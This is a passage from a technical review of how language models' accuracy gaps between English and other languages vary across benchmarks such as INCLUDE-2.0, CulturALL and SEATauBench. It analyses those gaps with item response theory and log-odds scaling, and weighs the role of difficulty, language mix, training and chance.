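| Aya Expanse (8B, 32B) | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| Gemma 3 (4B, 27B) | 9.2 | 4.0 |
| Qwen 3 (8B, 32B) | 9.6 | 7.3 |
| Apertus (8B, 70B) | 9.2 | 9.2 |

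The gap is smaller for the larger model in four of the five families and unchanged in the fifth. The regression also included much smaller models, down to 0.27 billion parameters. If those models mostly guess in both languages, they have almost no gap, which could hide a gap that shrinks with size among the larger ones. Six model families are also too few to estimate the effect of size precisely.

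Some of the data look faulty. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 94% in Turkish but 32% in Galician, a language close to Portuguese, and no other model did better in Galician. Wrong answer keys are a more likely explanation than an inability to read Galician. The models as a group did no better than guessing in either language on 13.6% of the questions about local facts. The share was 34% for Ghana and 30% for Nigeria. Missing knowledge probably explains many of these results. But on about half of these questions for Ghana, the models did significantly worse than guessing, so they tended to choose the same answers that the key marks as wrong, and some of those answers may be right.

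Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best average but came first in 55 of the 91 languages. Its deficit was statistically significant in only eight of the other 36. In Turkish, for example, GPT-5.5 was ahead by half a point. In Oromo, the top score was 27%, and a model's rank was almost unrelated to its overall rank.

MMMLU, an older test made up of the MMLU exam questions in 14 languages other than English, leaves much less room for improvement. Gemma 4 31B, a medium-sized open model, scores 88.4% on it, compared with 67.3% on INCLUDE-2.0. Part of that difference comes from the languages, since INCLUDE-2.0 has 32 African ones. Still, stronger models can gain at most 12 points over Gemma on MMMLU, and wrong labels and translations probably account for some of those points. MMMLU can therefore hardly separate the strongest models of late 2026. The best score on INCLUDE-2.0 is 79.7%, though the models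 that reached it already have successors.

### CulturALL: the widest gap is in the middle

Exam questions seldom resemble what people ask a chatbot. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,610 questions set in everyday situations, covering 14 languages and 51 countries and regions. One Chinese question is about flowers for a festival in late August. To answer it, a model has to work out which festival it is, recall its customs and know what the different flowers stand for. When at least two of three older models could answer a question, the writers tried to make it harder, for instance by replacing Hong Kong with a little-known hiking trail there.

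Lin and colleagues tested eight models from 2025 in 15 settings, which varied in the amount of reasoning and whether web search was available. They called a question easy if it was answered correctly in 10 to 14 of the settings, medium if in 5 to 9, and hard if in at most 4. The table compares the best commercial system with the best open one.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 470 | 700 | 1,440 |
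| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search | 92.6 | 65.7 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, without web search | 67.2 | 33.6 | 4.7 |
| Gemini's lead | 25.3 | 32.1 | 13.8 |
| Gemini's lead without web search | 23.6 | 26.0 | 5.4 |

The gap between commercial and open models is widest on medium questions and narrowest on hard ones, so Lin and colleagues' claim that it grows as tasks get easier is only partly right. Web search doesn't explain this pattern, since it remains when neither model searches. The gap between languages on generated puzzles follows a similar pattern.

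This result is evidence against the claim that harder tasks widen gaps, but it is weaker than it looks because Lin and colleagues used the same 15 settings to sort the questions by difficulty and to measure the gaps. Ten of the settings used Gemini, GPT-5 or Claude, and five used Qwen models. A question that all ten got right and all five got wrong counted as easy, even though it had the largest possible gap. Lin and colleagues also removed every question that all 15 settings got right, where the gap was zero. Both choices widen the gap on the easy questions. Sorting the questions by the answers of other models would give a fairer test.

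The result also depends on measuring the gap in percentage points. Gemini scores 18.5% on hard questions, so its lead there can't exceed 18.5 points. The ratio between the two scores grows with difficulty. Gemini's score is 1.4 times Qwen's on easy questions, 2.0 times on medium ones and 4.0 times on hard ones.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse in English here too, scoring 36.4% on English translations and 44.5% on the originals. The writers avoided naming the country where they could, so the language was often a clue that translation removed. That can't explain the similar result on INCLUDE-2.0, where every prompt names the country.

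### Missing knowledge or unstable answers

When a model answers a question correctly in Hindi but not in Hebrew, it may be unable to recall the fact in Hebrew, or it may only be less confident of it. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, tried to distinguish these two explanations by asking the same question many times.

One of their questions is when Kreeda Bharti was established. The answer, 1992, comes from a Wikipedia article that exists only in Hindi. If the model had no access to the fact in Hebrew, its Hebrew answers would be guesses unrelated to 1992. If it were only unsure, its answers would scatter around 1992 and average out close to it.

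For answers that aren't numbers, Piratla and colleagues describe a model's choice with two quantities. Each possible answer $i$ has a preference $z_i$, and $\alpha$ determines how firmly the model sticks to its preferences. The relative probability of two answers is

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = e^{\alpha(z_i - z_j)} .$$

If a model is only less sure in Hebrew than in Hindi, it has the same preferences in both languages but a smaller $\alpha$ in Hebrew. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the odds in Hindi are 9 to 1 in favour of the right one. Halving $\alpha$ takes the square root of the odds, so in Hebrew they are 3 to 1. A single answer is then right 90% of the time in Hindi and 75% in Hebrew, but the majority of nine Hebrew answers is right 95% of the time. If the model can't access the fact in Hebrew, its preferences differ between the languages. With odds of 3 to 1 in favour of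 the wrong answer, the majority of nine is right only 5% of the time. Taking the majority of repeated answers therefore narrows the accuracy gap between the languages if the model is unsure in Hebrew, and widens it if the model favours a wrong answer there.

Piratla and colleagues collected ten answers per question from each of five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used ECLeKTic, a set of questions from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language, and a version of MMLU that mixes languages within a question. On both, averaging more answers brought the results in different languages closer together. They estimate that on about 90% of the ECLeKTic questions and 95% of the MMLU ones, the model favored the same answers across languages and was only unsure of them.

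The narrowing alone is weak evidence. On ECLeKTic, Piratla and colleagues turned each answer into a vector and measured the distance between the averages for two languages. If the answers have true means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, the expected squared distance between two averages of $n$ answers is

$$\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}{n} .$$

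The second term shrinks as $n$ grows even if the model can't access the fact at all in one language, so the relevant measure is the distance that remains. On 90% of questions, the remaining distance was no larger than the usual distance between two correct answers. These include questions that the model got right in both languages from the start, so the figure doesn't mean that uncertainty causes 90% of the errors.

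Another of their results is more convincing. When a model gave nearly the same answer every time in the original language, its majority answer in other languages usually matched. If facts were locked inside one language, being sure in Hindi wouldn't help in Hebrew. (A fact that a model knows firmly may also appear in more languages on the web, which could produce some of the same pattern.)

Making a model less random is not a substitute for asking it repeatedly. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave years for Kreeda Bharti that averaged 1991.7 at its normal setting, but it answered 1986 every time with randomness removed.

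Adding five translations of a question to the prompt also raised the share of cases in which a model was right in both languages, from 50.9% to 54.8% for GPT-5 and from 23.7% to 35.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Piratla and colleagues treat this as another form of averaging, but the translations also contain names in other spellings, and names are a large part of the problem. In a separate test with Gemini 2.0 models, keeping names in their original spelling recovered 60% to 70% of the lost accuracy.

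### Agents in Southeast Asian languages

An unsure model can often recover if asked again, but by then an agent, a model that acts through software tools, may already have changed a booking. In *SEATauBench*, Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026) adapted an English test of customer-service agents to Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino. The agent talks to a customer played by another model, follows the company's rules, and looks up or changes records for an airline, a shop or a phone company. They moved the test out of English in stages to see which part causes trouble. The table shows the average success rate of the three agents, GPT-5-mini, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B.

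| Part of the test in the other language | Success |
|---|---|
| None (all English) | 62% |
| Conversation | 61% |
| Descriptions of the tools | 55% |
| Conversation, tools, rules and records | 51% |

Changing only the language of the conversation made almost no difference. The 55% is not quite comparable because it covers two of the three agents. When everything was in the other language, the success rate was 58% in Chinese, 51% or 52% in Vietnamese, Indonesian and Filipino, and 45% in Thai.

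As in the long merchant puzzles, small weaknesses add up over many steps, and one missed action makes the whole task a failure. Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time in English and 96% of the time in Thai. On a task with one step, the gap is 2 points. With ten steps it is

$$0.98^{10} - 0.96^{10} \approx 0.817 - 0.665 = 0.152,$$

or 15 points.

Nguyen and colleagues examined 16 cases from the phone-company tasks in which at least one run had solved a task in English but none had in the other language. In ten cases the agent didn't finish topping up the customer's data, and in ten it didn't finish a fix to the customer's phone, such as turning on Wi-Fi calling. Five cases had both problems. Agents did comparatively well on the phone-company tasks. Nobody has made the same check on the shop tasks, where at least 15 tasks showed the same gap between English and Indonesian alone.

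GPT-5-mini's most common mistakes were leaving out a required action, breaking a rule and misreading the request, at roughly 3 to 6 of each per 100 turns. Mistakes in filling in a tool's fields stayed below one per 100 turns, even when everything was in a language other than English. The agent could mostly use the tools, but lost track of what the rules and the customer required. The simulated customer also made more serious mistakes outside English, so the agent did not cause every failure.

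*XHotpotQA* (Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2026) reports a similar contrast in questions that require facts from two passages. Answer F1 was 10 to 16 points lower when neither passage was in the question's language than when one was, but the score for picking out the relevant sentences was less than 2 points lower.

Translation could also have made the agents' work harder by introducing mismatched item names, but these don't seem to be the main reason for the failures. Nguyen and colleagues found that 2,849 of the 14,890 items in the shop's translated orders had a name that didn't match the catalogue. They corrected the names for later users, but their published results come from the uncorrected version. Vietnamese had the most mismatches, 820, and Filipino the fewest, 140, yet agents solved 91% of the shop tasks at least once in Vietnamese and 85% in Filipino.

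Success in English predicted average success in the other languages well, with correlations from 0.90 to 0.96. It was less good at predicting whether an agent that solves a task once will solve it three times in a row, with correlations from 0.49 for Thai to 0.88 for Chinese. Each correlation is based on only nine averages, one for each agent in each of the three businesses.

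## Why gaps grow and shrink with difficulty

The gap between English and other languages on the generated puzzles was widest at medium difficulty, as was the gap between commercial and open models on CulturALL. Item response theory, a statistical method for analysing exams and psychological tests, explains why this pattern is common. It puts the test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty on one scale, and the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between them.

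### Ability minus difficulty

In the simplest version, a model with ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}} .$$

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. If ability and difficulty are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. It rises towards 100% for easier questions and falls towards 0% for harder ones.

Suppose that model A has an ability of 2 and model B an ability of 1. The table shows their scores in per cent.

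| Difficulty | −2 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98.2 | 88.1 | 62.2 | 26.9 | 4.7 |
| Model B | 95.3 | 73.1 | 37.8 | 11.9 | 1.8 |
| Gap | 3 | 15 | 24 | 15 | 3 |
| Gap with three answer options | 2 | 10 | 16 | 10 | 2 |

A is always ahead by one unit of ability, but its lead in points rises from 3 to 24 and then falls back to 3 as the test gets harder. The lead peaks when the difficulty is halfway between the two abilities. For two weak models, that peak comes at a low difficulty, so a harder test may only bring them closer together. This fits the results on INCLUDE-2.0, where Gemini 3.5 Flash's lead over Gemma 4 31B grew with difficulty, but its lead over the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B was widest on the easiest questions.

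The last row of the table allows for guessing. If a model that doesn't know the answer still has a chance $c$ of getting it right, the formula becomes

$$p=c+\frac{1-c}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}} .$$

With three answer options, as on XNLI, $c$ is 1/3 and every gap shrinks by a third.

Questions can also differ in how sharply they separate models. A fuller version of the formula multiplies $\theta-b$ by a number $a$, called discrimination. A larger $a$ makes the curve steeper. Without guessing, doubling $a$ from 1 to 2 widens the gap at difficulty 1.5 from 24 points to 46, but narrows the gap at difficulty −2 from 3 points to 0.2.

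A benchmark's average difficulty isn't enough to predict the gap either. If half the questions have a difficulty of −2 and half have 5, the average is 1.5, but A leads by only 3 points, compared with 24 when every question has a difficulty of 1.5.

### Points are not a common unit

Ten points on one benchmark can therefore reflect a larger or smaller difference in ability than ten points on another. Psychologists have long had the same problem with memory tests. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagines an experiment in which recall falls by more percentage points under one condition than under another. Whether people forgot faster under the first condition depends on how the share of right answers relates to the quality of the memory. Loftus draws four possible relations, two of which preserve the difference in forgetting, while one removes it and one reverses it.

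*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an everyday example. On a 100-kilometre drive, going at 50 km/h instead of 40 saves 30 minutes, but the same 10 km/h increase from 60 to 70 saves only about 14.

If we know only that better memory gives higher scores, Loftus accepts that the gap between two conditions has changed only when their order reverses. On language benchmarks, that means a different model scores higher on each task. For example, XLM-R beat Llama 3.1 8B at tagging parts of speech in the target languages but was slightly behind on inference. No rescaling of the scores can undo such a reversal, though chance might explain a small lead. If the same model scores higher on both tasks, we need an assumption about the scale to decide on which task its lead is larger.

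The formula with guessing provides one. Solving it for $\theta-b$ gives

$$\theta-b=\ln\frac{p-c}{1-p} .$$

The right-hand side is the log-odds corrected for chance. If the formula holds, subtracting one model's value from another's gives their difference in ability at any difficulty. With three answer options, A and B score 74.8% and 58.5% at difficulty 1.5, which convert to 0.5 and −0.5, a difference of 1.

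In English, mBERT's lead over LASER is larger on XNLI than on MLDoc in points (8.2 versus 4.3) but slightly smaller in log-odds (0.56 versus 0.62), so the wider gap on XNLI may come entirely from the scale. In *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, the gap still widens after conversion to log-odds, with the two-language models' lead over the word-embedding model rising from −0.1 on MLDoc to 1.1 on XQuAD.

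The conversion has several weaknesses:

- Scores near chance become very unstable. The word-embedding model scored 34.8% on XNLI in Swahili, and one point less would lower its log-odds by 1.2, more than the whole difference between A and B. A score at or below chance has no log-odds at all.
- The right value of $c$ is uncertain. With the hypothesis-only classifier's 53% as the baseline instead of 33%, mBERT's lead on XNLI becomes 0.71, larger than its lead on MLDoc.
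- Mixed difficulty distorts the result. On the benchmark with half its questions at −2 and half at 5, the difference between A and B comes out as 0.12 instead of 1.
- XQuAD's F1 isn't the share of right answers that the formula assumes.

### Fitting the curves to real benchmarks

Researchers can avoid the problem of mixed difficulty by fitting a curve to each question. According to the overview *Item Response Theory* (2021), total scores work well when everyone answers the same questions, but less well when people get different ones. *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (2016), an early application of the method to sentence-pair inference, repeatedly removed questions that fitted the curves badly or barely separated test-takers, and used the rest as a scale of ability.

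In *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021) fitted the version of item response theory with guessing and discrimination to 29 English datasets, using 18 models, each saved at five points in training. For each question, they calculated the slope of the curve at the best model's ability, which shows how well the question separates models near that level. By this measure, MultiNLI, from which XNLI takes its training data, was already largely saturated.

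A dataset on which RoBERTa was far from human performance didn't necessarily separate strong models well. Across 22 datasets, the correlation between that distance and the slope measuring separation was only 0.21.

Vania and colleagues also found the highest discrimination in tests where a model marks the answer in a passage, possibly because there are many possible answers. XQuAD has this format, so its wide gaps may partly come from steeper curves rather than greater difficulty. Converting to log-odds doesn't correct for this, because a steeper curve also widens the gap in log-odds.

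The same formula can describe whole benchmarks instead of single questions. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, giving each model one ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted curves explained an average of 81% of the variation. But a single ability score doesn't capture some of the models' specialisation. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Ho and colleagues also think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, where most scores were still on the flat, low part of the curve.

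Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (November 2026) applied the method to translated benchmarks in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* They tested about 100 models with fewer than 20 billion parameters on MGSM's maths problems in 11 languages and Global MMLU's exam questions in seven. They fitted separate curves for each language and checked whether the same questions were hard in every language.

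The difficulty rankings of questions agreed only moderately across languages. On MGSM, the correlation between rankings was 0.72 for German and Russian but 0.19 for French and Telugu. Discrimination, or how well a question separates stronger models from weaker ones, varied even more between languages than difficulty did. After allowing for some languages being harder overall, Dhar and colleagues found that 48% of the MGSM questions they tested and 32% of the Global MMLU ones were significantly easier or harder than in English. Swahili had the largest share of these questions on Global MMLU, at 69%, and tied with Telugu for the largest on MGSM, at 63%. Translation errors probably cause some of these shifts, since MGSM is known to contain them.

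Sorting questions by their English results may therefore give a poor measure of their difficulty in Telugu. Model rankings are less affected. When Dhar and colleagues picked half of the MGSM questions by their difficulty in one language, scores on that half ranked models in another language almost as the full test did, with a typical correlation of 0.95. But random halves gave about the same correlation within a single language, so this result doesn't show that the difficulty estimates helped.

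### The mix of languages

The gap between two methods can also change from one benchmark to another for reasons other than difficulty. The languages may differ, the tasks may need different knowledge, one method may have had more suitable training data, or the change may be due to chance.

To rule out the choice of languages as the reason a gap changes, researchers need to compare the same models in the same languages on both tasks. The comparison of LASER and mBERT comes closest to this, and the apparent widening of the gap between them disappeared in the five languages that MLDoc and XNLI share.

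Even when tasks are tested on the same languages, a language that helps with one task may not help with another. Faisal and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *An Efficient Approach for Studying Cross-Lingual Transfer in Multilingual Language Models*, tried to separate the effect of a language from that of a task. They trained a small add-on module for each task once, using data in many languages. Then they briefly trained mBERT on raw text in one further language and measured how much this helped or hurt the task in others. They compared three tasks on the same 62 target languages, and only the language rankings for parsing and name-finding were positively correlated, at 0.4.

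### Words, structure and facts

Tasks also differ in what a model has to know about the target language. In *From Zero to Hero*, Lauscher, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) looked for features of a language that predict how well mBERT and the smaller XLM-R transfer to it from English. They compared three lower-level tasks (parsing, tagging parts of speech and finding names) with two higher-level ones, XNLI and XQuAD. The table shows how strongly transfer scores correlated with a language's syntactic similarity to English and with the amount of pretraining text in that language.

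| | Syntax, mBERT | Syntax, XLM-R | Amount of text, mBERT | Amount of text, XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Parts of speech | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Names | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| XNLI | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| XQuAD | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

Lauscher and colleagues conclude that similarity to English matters most for lower-level tasks, while the amount of text is crucial for higher-level ones. They suggest that a model needs more text to learn meanings than to learn simpler facts about structure. When they combined features to predict mBERT's scores, syntax alone was enough for parsing and tagging, the amount of text alone was enough for XQuAD, and both were needed for XNLI.

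The contrast is less clear than their conclusion suggests. Syntax correlates with XNLI scores about as strongly as with tagging scores. For names, the best single predictor was similarity in sounds, but this can hardly help a model that reads text, so it probably reflects something else. Each correlation is based on only 10 to 14 languages, and the two groups of tasks share only five, so the mix of languages could cause part of the difference. The researchers also fine-tuned the whole encoder for the higher-level tasks but froze it for the others.

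As on XTREME, a task's difficulty in English did not predict its transfer gap well. Tagging is the easiest of the five tasks in English and XQuAD the hardest, but across four shared languages (Chinese, Turkish, Russian and Arabic), mBERT scores an average of 32.5 points lower than in English on tagging and 25.3 points lower on XQuAD. These averages exclude Hindi and Hebrew because their published losses are identical on all three lower-level tasks for both models, which looks like a copying error.

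A few labelled examples in the target language again helped some tasks much more than others. Ten sentences raised mBERT's parsing score by an average of 13.7 points, while 1,000 sentence pairs raised its XNLI score by only 2.2. A model can apparently learn the language's structure quickly from parsing examples, but a thousand inference examples can't make up for vocabulary it has learned poorly.

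Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve (2025), in *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer*, repeated this kind of analysis with 263 languages and many source languages besides English. Similar syntax was again the best predictor for parsing and tagging, though the correlations were lower, at 0.57 and 0.37. For topic classification on SIB-200, the best predictor depended on the model. For a classifier that counted short strings of letters, the best predictor was the share of three-letter strings the two languages had in common.

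When the classifier used mBERT's vectors instead, no kind of similarity predicted accuracy well, but accuracy averaged 68% if pretraining had included both languages and 33% if it had included neither. Both classifiers had the same task and sentences, so what transfers well depends on the method as well as the task.

To isolate the effect of facts, researchers can ask the same questions with and without the facts needed to answer them. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners*, come closest to this. They fine-tuned four language models in English on questions that require both facts and reasoning, then tested them in nine other languages. Their measure starts from the questions a model gets right in English, takes the share $s$ that it also gets right in the target language, and corrects it for the chance $c$ of guessing:

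$$\text{transfer ratio}=\frac{s-c}{1-c} .$$

The ratio was higher in every language when the prompt supplied the facts. For the model studied in more detail, it fell as the prompt supplied fewer facts. On artificial puzzles that needed no outside facts, the ratio often exceeded 90% in seven of the nine languages. This suggests that reasoning transfers across languages better than factual recall does.

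Supplying the facts also makes the questions easier, which weakens the comparison with and without facts. The correction for chance doesn't fully remove this effect. Suppose a model knows 30% of the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, guesses the rest, and transfers everything it knows. It gets 65% right in English, but it knew fewer than half of those answers, so its transfer ratio is only 46%. If it knew 80% of the answers, the ratio would be 89%. Supplying the facts can therefore raise the ratio even if transfer is perfect both times. A fairer test would compare a set of questions with the facts to a set without them, chosen so that the model does equally well on both in English.

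For words and structure, the four-task comparison comes closest, with its wider gap on PAWS-X than on MLDoc at similar English scores.

### The training signal

To find out what LASER's translated training sentences contribute, researchers need to train the same network with and without them and test both versions on an easy and a hard task. Lample and Conneau came closest when they added translated pairs to a model much like mBERT, but they compared the results only on XNLI, so we know that translations help with inference but not whether they help less with classifying news stories.

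Training data may also suit one benchmark better than another. Artetxe and Schwenk think LASER did poorly on MLDoc's Japanese stories because the stories differed in subject matter and sentence length from the translated sentences it was trained on. Such a mismatch can change a method's lead even when difficulty stays the same.

The gap also depends on how much of the network researchers train on the task. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Performance Gap in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned XLM-R on English XNLI data and measured its transfer gap throughout training. The gap reached about 13 points, and most of it appeared in the first fifth of training. When they trained only the last layer, the gap was about 9 points, but the average score fell from 74.7% to 60.5%.

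This could explain part of mBERT's larger transfer gap on XNLI, since LASER's encoder stayed frozen. Testing each encoder both frozen and fine-tuned would show how much.

### Chance

A claim that a gap widened depends on four scores, from two models on each of two tasks, and each score varies between training runs. Ruling out chance requires training every model several times on both tasks. Keung and colleagues come closest to this, with ten runs of mBERT on MLDoc and XNLI, but they tested only one model.

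Their runs suggest a typical standard deviation of about 2.3 points on MLDoc and 0.9 on XNLI. If two models both vary this much and each has one run per task, the 95% margin for the change in their gap in one language is

$$1.96\sqrt{2\,(2.3^2+0.9^2)}\approx 6.8 \text{ points,}$$

before allowing for the choice of test items. With ten runs per model it would be about 2.2.

The four-task comparison used one run per model. The two-language models' lead over the word-embedding model grew from MLDoc to XNLI by 12.5 points in Chinese, 8.9 in German and 5.0 in Spanish. If those models vary as much from run to run as mBERT does, the increases in Chinese and German are larger than chance would normally produce, but the increase in Spanish is not.
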